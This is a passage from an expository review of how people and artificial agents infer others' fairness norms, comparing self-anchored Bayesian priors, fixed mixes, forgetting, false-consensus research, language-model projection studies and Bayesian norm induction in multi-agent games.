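When κ = 4 and θ = 1/6, the largest difference at which the Bayesian anchor still helps falls from 0.30 after 6 choices to 0.27 after 60, and never drops below 0.26. Under the fixed mix, it falls to 0.10 after 60 choices and keeps shrinking. An unsuitable anchor also adds much less error under the Bayesian rule. After 60 choices in the running example, the typical error (the square root of the expected squared error) is 0.06 with the Bayesian anchor, 0.05 with no anchor and 0.25 with the fixed mix.

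Minimising the error in the same formula gives the best anchor strength for a particular partner, κ = θ(1 − θ)/(s − θ)², which doesn't depend on the number of observations. The ideal anchor is worth 6 choices for the divider with θ = 0.6 and about a third of a choice for the one with θ = 1/6. The observer cannot calculate this strength for a stranger, because it would need to know θ already.

Tarantola and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations of the snack task, which used each of 61 participants' recorded preferences as the starting point for learning everyone else's. The best strategy that used these preferences only as a prior beat a neutral learner by 7.2 percentage points on the first trial, but the advantage almost vanished once learning levelled off. The best strategy that combined the prior with the persistent tilt did better still over the whole task, though its average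 advantage was only 0.71 points. With the strengths estimated from real participants, the advantage was 0.69 points when feedback was 80% reliable and 1.8 points when it was 60% reliable. As the error condition implies, an anchor is more useful when evidence is noisier. When the researchers generated preferences at random, so that one person's tastes did not predict another's, relying on one's own made performance worse.

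### From fairness rates to preference weights

The Beta rule needs the divider to face the same choice each time, because the fairness rate changes with the payoffs. Barnby, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Self-other generalisation shapes social interaction and is disrupted in borderline personality disorder*, used a rule with the same structure that avoids this restriction. It represents a partner by two preference weights, a and b, and assumes that the partner values an option at

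U = a · (own points) + b · max(own points − other's points, 0).

A negative b means that the partner dislikes being ahead. Before any observation, the participant's belief about the partner is a normal distribution centred on the participant's own weights:

P₀(a, b) = Normal(own a and b, σ_ref).

After each choice, Bayes' rule updates it:

P_t(a, b) ∝ P(choice t | a, b) · P_{t−1}(a, b).

The spread σ_ref plays the same role as κ, since a wider spread makes the anchor weaker. The researchers separately estimated each participant's σ_ref from the variability of that person's own choices.

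This rule gives nearly the same answers as the Beta rule in the 10-point game. With a set to 1, −b is the fairness weight β. If the observer's belief is centred on its own β of 0.73 with a spread of 0.17, the anchor is about as strong as κ = 4. The most probable β then implies a fairness rate of 0.44 after one even split in 6 and 0.21 after ten in 60, compared with 0.42 and 0.21 under the Beta rule. Unlike a count of earlier even splits, the estimate of β also lets the observer predict a choice between 5/5 and 8/4.

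The model includes neither beliefs about beliefs nor the assumption of a commonly known norm. Participants only watched and predicted, so they had no reason to work out what the partner expected of them.

In the experiment, 53 people without a psychiatric diagnosis made 36 choices themselves, then predicted 54 choices by a partner whom the researchers had designed to disagree with them about half the time. A self-anchored model fitted this group best. For 50 people with borderline personality disorder, a condition marked by unstable relationships and emotions, the best model had a starting point that was not based on their own preferences and was close to neutral on whether the partner minded being ahead. The first group predicted 77.2% of the partner's choices correctly and the second 72.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. One possible reason for the similar accuracy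 is that an anchor with κ = 4 has a weight of only 0.07 after 54 observations.

The self-anchored model could also fit the people with the disorder if it gave them a very wide spread for the weight on being ahead. It is generally hard to tell a very weak anchor on self from no anchor, because the centre of the prior stops mattering as κ approaches zero.

### Learning how strong the anchor should be

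An observer's own norm is evidence about a stranger only if the two have something in common. *How People Use Social Information to Find out What to Want*, a paper about how people weigh immediate rewards against later ones, makes this assumption explicit by treating a person's own preference and another's as independent draws from one reference population. The person knows the population's variance σ² but not its mean. The difference between two draws has variance 2σ², so a person with no other information should expect a stranger's preference to match their own, with variance 2σ² around that estimate. The anchor should therefore be stronger when people are more alike and σ² is smaller.

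The observer can estimate this variation from earlier partners. A Beta distribution with mean s has variance s(1 − s)/(κ + 1). If D² is the average squared difference between the observer's fairness rate and its partners' true rates, then matching the two gives

κ = s(1 − s)/D² − 1.

With s = 0.8, κ = 4 corresponds to a typical difference of 0.18. Suppose the observer has watched four earlier partners make 20 choices each, and they split evenly in 19, 18, 14 and 11 of them. The mean squared difference between their observed rates and 0.8 is 0.026, which gives a κ of about 5. Part of that variation is chance, because 20 choices give only an imprecise estimate of a partner's rate. Subtracting the expected sampling variance of 0.008 leaves 0.018, which raises κ to nearly 8. If D² is at least s(1 − s), the formula gives a κ of zero or less, and the observer should stop using its own norm as an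 anchor.

The current partner's choices are also evidence about κ, the anchor's strength. With s = 0.8, one fair choice in 6 is about twice as likely if κ is 1 as if it is 4. An observer who considered these two values equally likely beforehand should therefore assign a probability of two thirds to κ = 1. Averaging over both values gives an estimate of 0.31, compared with 0.42 if κ is fixed at 4. Uncertainty about the anchor's strength therefore helps the observer recognise an unusual partner sooner.

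### Replacing self with a population mean

If most earlier partners were less fair than the observer, weakening the anchor only partly corrects the estimate, because the anchor is also too high. Suppose fairness rates in the population have mean m and variance v. A random partner's rate has an expected squared distance of v from the mean but v + (s − m)² from the observer's own rate s, so the mean is the better anchor for an observer who knows it. With m = 0.5 and κ still 4, the estimate after one fair choice in 6 is 0.30.

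An observer who doesn't know the mean can estimate it by averaging its own rate with those of earlier partners. If it knows j partners well and everyone comes from the same population, the expected squared distance from this average to a new partner's rate is v(1 + 1/(j + 1)). This is 2v with no earlier partners and 1.2v with four. With four, the observer's own norm has the same weight in the average as each partner's, one fifth.

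The Utility Bayesian Model of Stanley and colleagues starts from a population prior and does not use the predictor's own preferences. The accuracy of such a prior depends on the beliefs behind it. Their participants correctly expected strangers to care mostly about themselves, but also expected them to mind being behind more than being ahead, while the choosers' decisions showed the opposite.

A prior can also include both self and population. In the snack task, Tarantola and colleagues set the starting probability that the partner preferred item A to

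P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(c₁Δv + c₂ρ)]),

where Δv is how much more the participant would pay for A than for the alternative, ρ is the share of other participants who valued A more, minus one half, and c₁ and c₂ are fitted weights. Adding popularity improved the model's predictions for people who knew they were learning someone's tastes. It made no reliable difference for a separate group who did the same task without knowing that the answers were another person's choices.

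Benistant, Guigon and colleagues (2026), in *Social learning dynamically shapes moral decision-making by biasing subjective valuation*, tested whether people carry over what they learned about earlier partners. Participants predicted whether members of two groups would misreport a die roll for money, making 50 predictions for each group. The researchers compared three priors, based on the participant's own preferences, the preferences learned from the previous group, or both. The self-based prior fitted best, and participants' estimates still converged towards each group's actual rate of cheating. Because the researchers had programmed one group to be honest and the other dishonest, the first group was a poor guide to the second, so the result doesn't show that it is wise to ignore earlier partners.

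One's own norm may also change through contact with others. In Barnby and colleagues' best model for people without a diagnosis, the partner's choices could shift participants' own preferences. An anchor that shifts in this way partly reflects earlier partners, even if the observer thinks of it as purely its own. Benistant and colleagues found less evidence of such a shift. Their participants cheated more after observing the dishonest group, but in the best model this came from a temporary bias in how they valued cheating, and their underlying preferences did not change.

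A newcomer's own norms and those of the general population may both be poor starting points for inferring the norms of an established group. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) simulated experienced agents that started with high confidence in particular norms. Newcomers started with a low probability for every possible norm, such as a duty to clean a polluted river, then raised the probability of the norms that best explained what others did. These newcomers had no norms of their own to project, but they had to rely entirely on their observations.

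### Allowing for different types of partner

An observer that uses a single Beta distribution centred on its own norm models a very selfish partner as an extreme case of someone like itself. It could instead consider several types of partner, each with its own distribution. In *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference* (2026), for example, a simulated agent that decides how much to invest with each partner starts by assigning a probability of one quarter to each of four types.

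Suppose the observer thinks a divider is equally likely to be like the observer, with a mean fairness rate of 0.8, or self-interested, with a mean of 0.2. Both distributions have strength 4. One fair choice in 6 is about 11 times as likely from the self-interested type, so the probability that the divider is like the observer falls from 0.5 to 0.09. The estimated fairness rate is 0.42 if the divider is like the observer, as before, and 0.18 if it is self-interested. Weighting these estimates by their probabilities gives 0.20. An observer using only the single anchor would not reach that estimate even after 60 choices. An observer that started with a probability of 0.9 that the divider was like itself would arrive at 0.29.

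This allows partners to vary within each type, unlike the fixed-type models that Stanley and colleagues found to predict people's answers poorly. The types may also come from memories of particular people. Barnby and colleagues suggest that the neutral starting beliefs of people with borderline personality disorder could reflect a mixture of their own preferences and a strong, perhaps negative, impression of someone else, although the study did not measure such impressions.

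### Forgetting old evidence

All these rules assume that the partner's norm stays the same. If it does, the estimate should settle. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026), for example, simulated agents become less uncertain about a partner with each interaction. But a divider may also be learning what the observer considers fair and changing its behaviour accordingly, which would make its early choices misleading.

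Suppose the divider splits evenly in ten of its first 60 choices, then adapts and splits evenly in 18 of the next 20. The Bayesian estimate is 31.2/84, or 0.37, because the rule weights all choices equally, however old they are. The observer can instead forget gradually by multiplying its counts of fair and unfair choices, both real and imaginary, by 0.9 before adding each new choice. If the fair choices are spread evenly through each period, its estimate after all 80 choices is about 0.81.

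Discounting old choices makes the estimate less precise for partners who don't change. The total weight of the remembered choices levels off at 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10, so new evidence keeps moving the estimate. For a divider whose rate stays at 1/6, the estimate still varies with a standard deviation of about 0.09, however long the observer watches. A sliding window has a similar effect but drops old evidence abruptly. The theory-of-mind module in *Reading the Room*, for instance, keeps a record of only the last 10 debates.

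Gradual forgetting is closely related to the learning-rate models that psychologists often use. In *Social Learning and Preferences in Adolescents With Conduct Problems*, researchers asked participants how many of 10 other players they expected to choose a given option, then modelled their changing expectations with a learning rate, which determines how strongly each surprise affects the next expectation. A constant learning rate of 0.1 gives recent choices the same relative weights as a forgetting factor of 0.9. Under the Bayesian rule without forgetting, the learning rate is 1/(κ + n), which shrinks with every choice.

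These rules can be hard to tell apart when the partner is stable. Tarantola and colleagues got comparable results when they replaced Bayesian learning with a learning-rate rule. They also noted that their task kept the reliability of feedback constant, so it could not show whether relying on one's own preferences still helps when the right answer changes over time. An observer whose estimate has stopped changing may still not have learned enough. In *NormGym*, language models did most of their learning early and then made little progress, even though they kept receiving evidence and their beliefs about the norm were still incomplete.

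An observer who forgets must also decide whether to let the anchor fade. In the calculation above, the imaginary choices faded along with the real ones, so the observer's own norm soon had almost no influence. If the observer instead keeps the anchor at κ = 4 and forgets only the partner's choices, the weight on self never falls below 4/14, or 0.29. The rule then becomes a fixed mix, and the estimate again fails to converge. For a divider whose rate is 1/6, it hovers around 0.35 indefinitely.

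## When self-anchoring helps and when it misleads

Psychologists have argued since the 1970s about whether people rely too heavily on their own views when they judge others, and researchers have recently asked the same question about machines.

### The dispute over false consensus

In 1977, Lee Ross, David Greene and Pamela House asked students to walk around campus wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's", and to estimate what share of other students would agree to do it. Students who agreed estimated about 62% on average, and those who refused estimated about 33%. The researchers called this the false consensus effect, in which people think a choice is more common if they have made it themselves. Both groups were estimating the same number, so at least one group was wrong.

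Robyn Dawes argued in 1989 that such a gap can arise without any error of reasoning. Suppose the students initially consider every share of others agreeing, from 0 to 100%, equally likely. A student's own choice is then one observation from the population. Under the Beta rule, with one imaginary student on each side, a student who agreed should expect (1 + 1)/(2 + 1), or two thirds, of the others to agree, while one who refused should expect one third. Correct reasoning would therefore produce a gap of 33 points, slightly more than the 29 points in the experiment.

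The justified gap shrinks as people learn more about others. If both students also see the choices of the same 20 strangers, their estimates should differ by only 1/23, or about 4 points. If each student gives their own choice as much weight as the choices of ten strangers, their estimates will differ by 10/32, or about 31 points. Dawes used the term "truly false consensus" only for gaps larger than the evidence justifies.

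Stephen Hoch defended projection in 1987, finding that people would often have predicted others' answers more accurately if they had relied more on their own. One person's answer helps to predict another's if the two tend to agree.

Joachim Krueger and Russell Clement, however, found in 1994 that people rely on their own answers more than the evidence justifies. Their participants gave their own answer more weight than a stranger's, even after the researchers had explained the bias and given them feedback. In 2000, the effect disappeared when Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel paid participants for accurate estimates and showed them the choices of a representative sample of others. It came back in a later study by the same pair, in which participants had to make a small effort to see what others had chosen and many did not.

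These findings are compatible if people can sensibly weigh their own choice against other choices they can see, but rely on their own when they would have to look for the evidence. The 10-point case makes this weighing easier because the observer sees every split. It is harder for an observer who has to remember how earlier partners behaved.

Dawes's defence also depends on the observer and the others coming from the same population. That is reasonable for a student judging other students, but a software agent is not obviously a sample of the people it deals with, so its own norm may be no evidence about theirs.

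### Adjusting away from oneself

Nicholas Epley, Boaz Keysar, Leaf Van Boven and Thomas Gilovich proposed in 2004 that people judge another's perspective by starting from their own and adjusting in steps until they reach an answer that seems plausible. Adjustment takes effort, so people's answers should be more self-centred under time pressure and less so when they have an incentive to be accurate. Their experiments supported both predictions.

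This process gives different estimates from Bayes' rule. Suppose an observer whose own fairness rate is 0.8 treats any rate inside a 95% Wilson confidence interval as plausible. After one even split in 6, the interval runs from 0.03 to 0.56. The observer moves down from 0.8 and stops at 0.56, whereas the Bayesian estimate with κ = 4 is 0.42. After ten even splits in 60, the interval runs from 0.09 to 0.28, so the observer stops at 0.28 instead of 0.21. More evidence improves the estimate under either rule, but an observer who adjusts and stops always ends up on the side of the plausible range nearer its own rate.

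In Epley and colleagues' account, how much an observer relies on its own norm also depends on effort, so an observer in a hurry may stay close to that norm even with plenty of evidence.

### Whether people project their sense of fairness

Two of the computational studies described earlier found evidence of self-anchoring in people. Tarantola and colleagues found it for snacks, and Barnby and colleagues (2025) found it for the division of points, at least among people without a psychiatric diagnosis. In a 2022 study, Joseph Barnby, Nichola Raihani and Peter Dayan reported that people predicted a partner's decisions more accurately when the partner's preferences resembled their own. People were also less inclined to think that a similar partner meant them harm. Self-anchoring would produce this difference in accuracy, because an observer's starting estimate is closer to the truth when the partner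 is similar.

Stanley and colleagues compared each student's own preferences with those the student initially attributed to others and found no sign of projection. If people project, students who dislike being ahead should expect others to dislike it too. The correlation between own and attributed weights was 0.06 for self-interest, 0.03 for altruism, 0.08 for being behind and −0.07 for being ahead. None of these was statistically significant, and neither was the largest correlation, 0.20, which was for an exponent that describes whether large gains for oneself count more or less than in proportion to their size.

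Noise in the estimates could hide a real correlation between people's own weights on being ahead and the weights they attribute to others. In the simulations described earlier, the estimated weight correlated with its true value at only 0.60. If attributed weights are equally hard to estimate, a true correlation of 0.5 would appear as 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.18. With 73 people, the 95% confidence interval around the observed −0.07 runs from about −0.30 to 0.16, which corresponds to a true correlation of up to 0.45. The result is evidence against strong projection of this weight but is compatible with moderate projection.

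Altruism is easier to estimate, with a correlation of 0.86 between true and estimated values. By the same calculation, the true correlation between own and attributed altruism is probably no higher than 0.35. Both limits may be too low, because the attributed weights describe what students believed before they saw a partner choose, and their later predictions provide little information about those beliefs.

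The studies also differ in how many partners each participant met. Barnby and colleagues' participants made predictions about only one partner, so they had little besides themselves to start from. Stanley and colleagues' participants met several, and what they learned from the first ones may have replaced their own preferences as a starting point. It also matters what people are predicting. Someone who has no idea which snacks strangers like has good reason to consult their own taste, but most people already have some idea of how selfish strangers are. With this knowledge, as with the representative sample in Engelmann and Strobel's experiment, one's own preferences add less information.

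In an experiment on bargaining, people's beliefs about others also differed from their own preferences. Ficici and Pfeffer (2008), in *Simultaneously Modeling Humans’ Preferences and their Beliefs about Others’ Preferences*, had 69 people play a game in which each player needed coloured chips to reach a goal on a board. A proposer offered to exchange chips, and a responder could accept the offer, take another player's offer or refuse both. The model of the proposer gave an offer O the expected value

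EU(O) = U(O) · P(accept O),

where U(O) is a weighted sum of the two players' gains and P(accept O) depends on the weights that the proposer believes the responder has. A generous offer can come from a generous proposer or from one who expects the responder to be demanding. Ficici and Pfeffer proved that, with enough varied offers, these two explanations lead to different behaviour, so the data can separate them.

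They then fitted several versions of the model to 536 offers and scored them by average negative log-likelihood, on which lower is better and random guessing scores 5.01. The version in which proposers thought responders shared their own weights scored 4.50, worse than the 4.42 for a version with no beliefs about the responder. Versions with accurate beliefs or freely fitted beliefs scored between 4.07 and 4.09.

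The worst-fitting version represents total projection, where no evidence can move the anchor, so its failure does not rule out a weaker anchor. The players also changed roles at random between rounds, so a proposer may have drawn on their own behaviour as a responder. If people value gains differently when they respond than when they propose, such projection would look like accurate knowledge of responders.

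### Agents that use themselves as a model

Designers sometimes build self-anchoring into artificial agents so that they don't have to train a separate model of every partner. In 2018, Roberta Raileanu and colleagues gave an agent a policy that took its own goal and its partner's goal as inputs. To infer the partner's goal, the agent ran its own policy from the partner's point of view and tried different goals until the policy predicted the partner's observed actions. This method assumes that the partner pursues a goal the way the agent would, but it allows their goals to differ.

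In *Episodic Future Thinking Mechanism for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lee and Kwon (2024) used a simulation of 21 automated vehicles on a highway to test what happens when an agent also assumes that others share its goal. Each vehicle had a "character", a set of weights on three parts of its reward, so some put more weight on speed and others on safety. One version of the agent watched the other vehicles, searched for the weights that made their actions most probable, and used those weights to predict what they would do next before choosing its own action. Another version skipped the search and assumed that every other vehicle shared the agent's own weights.

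| Types of driver on the road | Average reward when the agent infers weights | Average reward when it assumes its own |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,899 | 2,899 |
| 2 | 3,047 | 2,784 |
| 3 | 2,976 | 2,646 |
| 4 | 2,948 | 2,566 |
| 5 | 3,051 | 2,629 |

When there is only one type of driver, the assumption is true, and the version that projects does as well as the one that infers. When drivers differ, the version that projects does worse than both the one that infers and an agent that makes no predictions about other drivers. Total projection was also worse than having no model of others in the bargaining experiment, though that experiment measured how well a model explained people's behavior rather than how well an agent did.

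The two versions are at opposite extremes of anchor strength. The inferring agent uses only the other drivers' conduct, so its κ is zero, while the projecting agent's κ is infinite. Lee and Kwon tested no values in between. Their inferring agent also learned from long records, up to 1,000 steps in the tests of inference, and at that length a moderate anchor would make little difference. An anchor might have been more useful when the records were poor. Adding noise to the observations reduced the accuracy of the inferred characters from 99.6% to 69.5%, though the agent's reward held up when accuracy was about 90%.

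### Cooperation without seeing others' rewards

The agents that Mohamed and colleagues designed also judge others entirely by their own standards, but they project rewards and not plans. During training, every agent sees what all the others observe and do, but only its own reward. From its own experience, agent i fits a function fᵢ that predicts the reward for a step from what it observed, what it did and what it observed next. It then applies the function to agent j's steps and keeps a running score of how well j is doing:

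eᵢⱼ(t) = c · eᵢⱼ(t − 1) + fᵢ(j's observation, j's action, j's next observation),

where c is a number below 1 that makes older rewards count for less. The agent uses these scores in place of the others' true rewards when it applies a social preference, such as Fehr and Schmidt's inequity aversion or plain concern for others' average outcome. The researchers either added the resulting term to the agent's reward or used the estimates to change how strongly each action is reinforced.

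The agents played three test games in which selfish learning fails. In the five-agent version of Escape Room, three agents must each give up 1 point to pull a lever at the same moment, which opens a door worth 10 points to anyone standing at it. The best possible total is 17. Ordinary learners never pulled the lever and got nothing, while the best self-referenced learners reached that total. An agent that has gone through the door itself has learned what doing so is worth, so it can recognise the benefit to another agent.

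Clean Up requires some agents to clean a river, for no reward, so that apples keep growing for everyone. With five agents, learners with access to everyone's true rewards collected the most apples, 1,530 in total, but the poorest agent got none and the two poorest did 96% of the cleaning. Self-referenced agents with inequity aversion collected about 12% fewer apples, but each did roughly a fifth of the cleaning and ate roughly a fifth of the apples.

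In Commons Harvest, where apples grow back only if agents leave some uneaten, the best self-referenced learners achieved twice the total of ordinary learners. Learners with true rewards achieved an even higher total, but almost all of the extra went to one agent.

In Clean Up, the inequity-averse agents that relied on self-reference reached a fairer result than those that knew others' true rewards, but they also forecast how much each agent was about to gain. This stopped them from treating a cleaner as badly off when apples were about to grow for it. The agents with true rewards in the main comparison had no forecast, so the fairer result does not mean that an agent is better off guessing others' rewards than knowing them.

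Whether agents cooperate is also not a reliable sign of how accurate their estimates are. When each agent could see only a small window of the map, the estimated rewards still correlated with the true ones at 0.98 or more, but inequity-averse agents without memory collected nothing in Clean Up. The forecast caused the failure, since the agents collected 111 apples when the researchers removed it, and agents with true rewards also collected nothing when the researchers added it.

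Mohamed and colleagues also ran Clean Up with apples worth 2 points to two of the five agents and 1 point to the rest. The self-referenced learners still left the poorest agent better off than learners with true rewards did. With inequity aversion, the poorest agent ended with 224 points among self-referenced learners and 117 among learners with true rewards. With plain concern for others, the totals were 101 and 1.

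This result cannot settle whether self-reference misleads an agent that values things differently from its partners. Even the learners that could see the true rewards ignored the difference in value, so the agents who valued apples more ate about as many as the others and got about twice the return. The researchers point out that a real test needs agents that respond to the difference when they can see it, for instance because they strongly dislike being ahead.

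Suppose two self-anchoring agents have each eaten 10 apples, and each apple is worth 1 point to the first agent and 2 points to the second. Their true returns are 10 and 20, but the first agent credits both with 10 and the second credits both with 20, so both conclude that they are even. Because each agent applies its own values to everyone, it compares numbers of apples instead of benefits. This is harmless if the norm concerns equal numbers, as in an even split of 10 points. But if fairness means that both sides benefit equally, neither agent can detect the inequality, no matter how long it observes.

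The researchers suggest that an agent could use its own reward model as a prior and correct it based on what others do. This would be self-anchoring with updating, but they have not built it yet.

### Projection in language models

Choi, Hong and Kim (2024), in *People will agree what I think*, adapted Ross and colleagues' procedure for four language models current in early 2024. In one story, a class must vote on whether students write their term papers alone or in groups of three. The models played 40 student characters and estimated how many people would choose each option. They nearly always made the same choice here when left to decide, so the researchers told them which option they had chosen. Each model's estimates shifted significantly with its assigned choice in three of the four stories, though generally by less than people's do. In a second study, prompting the models to reason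 repeatedly reduced the effect.

Dawes's defence is harder to apply here. A person's real choice is a sample of what people do, but the researchers assigned both options to every character, so the assignment contained no information about real students. The models had no information about this procedure, so a model could treat the character's choice as one real student's opinion and shift its estimate accordingly. The experiment shows that the models' estimates follow the choice they are told they made, but it doesn't show that they give that choice too much weight.

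*Mind or Message?* tests this more directly, because its researchers knew the right answers. They had pairs of language models negotiate over five issues, such as the terms of a job offer, and gave each side a private table of how many points each outcome was worth to it. They then gave the finished transcripts to a language model that had not taken part, told it that it had its own stake in deals of this kind, and asked what one of the negotiators cared about most. This model's points table matched that negotiator's in one condition and was the inverse of it in the other, with the same transcript in both.

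The reader correctly named the negotiator's top priority 66.6% of the time with the matching table and 51.6% of the time with the inverted one, a difference of 15 points (95% confidence interval 10.9 to 19.1). Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Rewriting the negotiator's messages in a more assertive or more accommodating tone changed accuracy by only 5.3 points, and describing the negotiator as senior or junior did not change it.

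A simple mixture reproduces these two figures. Suppose the reader reports its own top priority a fraction p of the time and otherwise infers the negotiator's with accuracy a. Overall accuracy is then p + (1 − p)a with a matching table and (1 − p)a with an inverted one. The difference is p, so p = 0.15 and a = 0.516/0.85, or 0.61. If so, the model based most of its answers on the transcript but reported its own priority in about one case in seven. Other explanations could also fit, such as a smaller bias towards its own priorities in every answer.

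The researchers argue that a reader who relied only on inference would give the same answers in both conditions. That standard is too strict when the evidence is incomplete, because a Bayesian reader who starts from its own preferences would also give somewhat different answers. The stronger objection to projection here is that the researchers gave the two sides different top priorities in every negotiation, so a negotiator's own top priority was never its partner's. The models may not have known this, but their own preferences were still misleading evidence.

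The models did not project everything onto their partners. In each negotiation, both sides wanted the same outcome on one issue, so a negotiator who assumed that its partner was like itself would have found the agreement at once. The models missed it in 76.6% of deals, about as often as if they had picked at random among the deals acceptable to both sides. People make the same mistake, assuming that their interests conflict on an issue where they match. A negotiator can apparently assume that its partner cares about the same issues but wants the opposite on each of them.

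The models were better at predicting what their partner believed about them. They were right 72.5% of the time, although only 51.2% of those beliefs were correct. Both sides had read the same conversation, and the researchers suggest that the models relied more on this shared record than on any separate understanding of what the partner wanted.

One reader model produced all of the study's estimates, so other models may project more or less. But the effect appeared for both model families that wrote the transcripts and for both sides of the negotiation, with differences of 13.8 to 17.5 points.

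### Telling inference from similarity

An observer that only projects its own preferences is right whenever its partner is like itself, so it can score well on a test made up mostly of similar pairs without inferring anything. Suppose a benchmark asks for partners' top priorities, and 90% of its pairs share the same one. An observer that always reports its own priority scores 90%, while one that never projects and infers with 61% accuracy scores 61%. If only 10% of the pairs are alike, the first observer's score falls to 10% and the second's stays at 61%. *Mind or Message?* therefore recommends reporting accuracy separately for pairs with aligned and opposed preferences.

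Estimates can also correlate with the truth when observers have learned nothing about their partners. If observers' own fairness rates correlate with their partners' at 0.5, observers who simply report their own rates as estimates will match that correlation. Researchers can correct for this by predicting each estimate from both the observer's own rate and the partner's conduct. The weight on the partner's conduct then measures what the observer learned, unless the two predictors are too closely related for the analysis to separate their effects.

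*Mind or Message?* changed the observer's own preferences while holding the evidence fixed, which is more informative because any change in the estimate must come from the observer. Repeating this with increasing amounts of evidence would also reveal which rule the observer follows. The table compares two observers, who would themselves split evenly with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, when both see a divider who splits evenly one time in six. It gives the difference between their estimates under three rules: a Bayesian rule with κ = 4, a fixed mix that gives self a weight of 0.4, and a rule that adjusts until it reaches the 95% interval.

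| Choices seen | Bayesian rule | Fixed mix | Adjust and stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| 60 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.08 |
| 600 | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.00 |

The Bayesian rule and the fixed mix are indistinguishable after 6 choices but easy to tell apart after 60. A researcher who tested after only 6 could mistake a sensible prior for a lasting bias. An observer that only projected its own norms would show a difference of 0.60 in every row.

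*Mind or Message?* used each transcript at a single length, so it is unknown whether the 15-point difference would shrink with more evidence. The paper proposes, but does not test, asking a model to commit to a hypothesis about its partner before showing it its own payoffs. This order would prevent the model's own stake from influencing that hypothesis, but it would also remove a useful starting point when the two sides really are alike.

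## Assuming that the norm is shared

Even with a good starting estimate, the observer can misread a split if the divider doesn't know that they share a rule. To rule this out by explicit reasoning, the observer would need an endless series of estimates of what each thinks the other believes.

The number of such estimates grows quickly. Suppose an agent in a group of four wants a probability for each of 68 candidate norms. Its own estimates take 68 numbers. Tracking what each of the other three agents believes takes another 204, tracking what each of them believes about everyone else's beliefs takes 612 more, and the next level adds 1,836. An agent that assumes the norms are shared needs only the first 68. It supposes that a single set of norms exists and that the others know it and mostly comply, so it only has to estimate what the norms are.

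The assumption also lets the observer pool its evidence. It has to learn personal tastes one partner at a time, but it can learn a shared norm from everyone's conduct. Suppose the observer from earlier, with a fairness rate of 0.8 and an anchor strength of 4, sees four dividers each split evenly once in six choices. If it treats them separately, it estimates a rate of 0.42 for each and still expects 0.8 from a fifth divider it has never seen. If it assumes they all follow one norm, it has 24 choices to learn from, 4 of them fair, and it estimates a rate of 7.2/28, or 0.26, for every divider, including the fifth.

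### How the method works

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) give the fullest account of learning under this assumption in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*. Their agents play a Markov game, the kind of repeated interaction used in multi-agent reinforcement learning. The paper adds norms, beliefs about norms and a penalty for breaking them, and calls the result a norm-augmented Markov game.

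Formally, a norm is a function ν that takes an agent's history of situations and actions, h, and returns 1 for a violation and 0 for compliance. An agent's belief in a norm is the probability it assigns to everyone complying nearly all the time. This definition concerns only conduct, so an agent can correctly believe in a norm that nobody approves of.

Each agent maximises an adjusted reward,

R′ = R − Σ P(ν) · C(ν) · ν(h),

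where R is its ordinary reward, P(ν) is its current belief in the norm, C(ν) is how much it minds violating that norm, and the sum runs over all the candidates. Suppose a divider's ordinary reward is its own points and its violation cost for an uneven split is 4. Choosing 8/2 over 5/5 gains it 3 points and costs it 4P, so it should split evenly once its belief in the norm exceeds 0.75.

Each candidate norm is either a prohibition or an obligation. A prohibition forbids actions that lead to a particular result, such as stepping onto a spot in someone else's territory that has apples on it. An obligation has a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, when more than 30% of the river is polluted, an agent in the cleaner role must clean it within 20 steps. The researchers generated 68 candidates by varying the conditions and thresholds.

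An agent infers which candidate norms hold by watching the others and working out how likely their actions would be under each norm. It assumes that the others pursue their own rewards while complying with the norms, and that they are certain what the norms are. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan acknowledge that the others may be unsure, but assuming certainty means the agent does not have to infer their beliefs.

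Behaviour that would make no sense without the norm is the strongest evidence for it. Suppose the observer applies the softmax rule, with a temperature of 1, to the divider described above. If the divider is certain of the norm, 8/2 is worth 4 to it and 5/5 is worth 5, so it splits evenly with probability 0.73. If there is no norm, 8/2 is worth 8 and the probability of an even split falls to 0.05. One even split therefore favours the norm by about 15 to 1. An observer who initially gives the norm a probability of 0.05 raises it to 0.45 after one even split, 0.93 after two and 0.99 after three. An 8/2 split is evidence against the norm, by about 3.5 to 1.

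These figures depend on the observer's assumptions. It attributes even splits to a norm because it assumes that the divider otherwise wants only points. A divider with a strong personal dislike of being ahead would produce the same record, and the observer could only tell the difference by watching other dividers, whose tastes vary. The observer also assumes that the divider is certain about the norm, which can mislead it. A divider who thinks the norm has a 50% chance of holding values 8/2 at 8 − 2 = 6 and chooses it with probability 0.73. The observer counts this choice as evidence against the norm, even though the divider would usually comply if it were sure the norm held.

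Any combination of the 68 norms might be in force, which makes about 3 × 10²⁰ possible sets. No agent could update a probability for each set, so the method updates each norm's probability separately. It calculates how likely the observed actions would be if that norm were the only one in force, then applies Bayes' rule.

An observer that updates its belief in each norm separately becomes too confident in norms that overlap. In the 10-point game, "split evenly" and "never keep more than 7" both rule out 8/2. If the observer's belief in each starts at 0.05, three even splits raise both to 0.99. If it considered the norms together, it would realise that either one is enough to explain the splits, and its belief in each would be only about one half.

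An agent with beliefs about the norms mostly plans for its own reward, minus penalties for breaking prohibitions. When something triggers an obligation, the agent switches to planning how to fulfil it. If it has several obligations, it deals with them in the order they arose. It can handle uncertainty about the norms by thresholding or sampling. With thresholding, it complies only with norms whose probability is above a set level. With sampling, it draws a set of norms at random according to its beliefs, complies with those for a while, then draws again, so it sometimes tries out norms it thinks unlikely.

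### Newcomers, turnover and convergence

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested these agents in an environment they adapted from Melting Pot, a multi-agent simulator by DeepMind. The environment combines parts of Clean Up and Commons Harvest, so agents again have to keep a river clean and leave some apples uneaten. Each agent has a marked territory and one of three roles: cleaner, farmer or "egalitarian". The researchers ran every condition 13 times.

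In the first experiment, a newcomer joined three experienced agents who were certain of five norms. It learned most of the norms within 300 steps, whereas earlier methods that learn by trial and error need millions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the earlier methods, because the newcomer started with a list of candidate norms that included the right ones and a reasonably accurate model of the environment.

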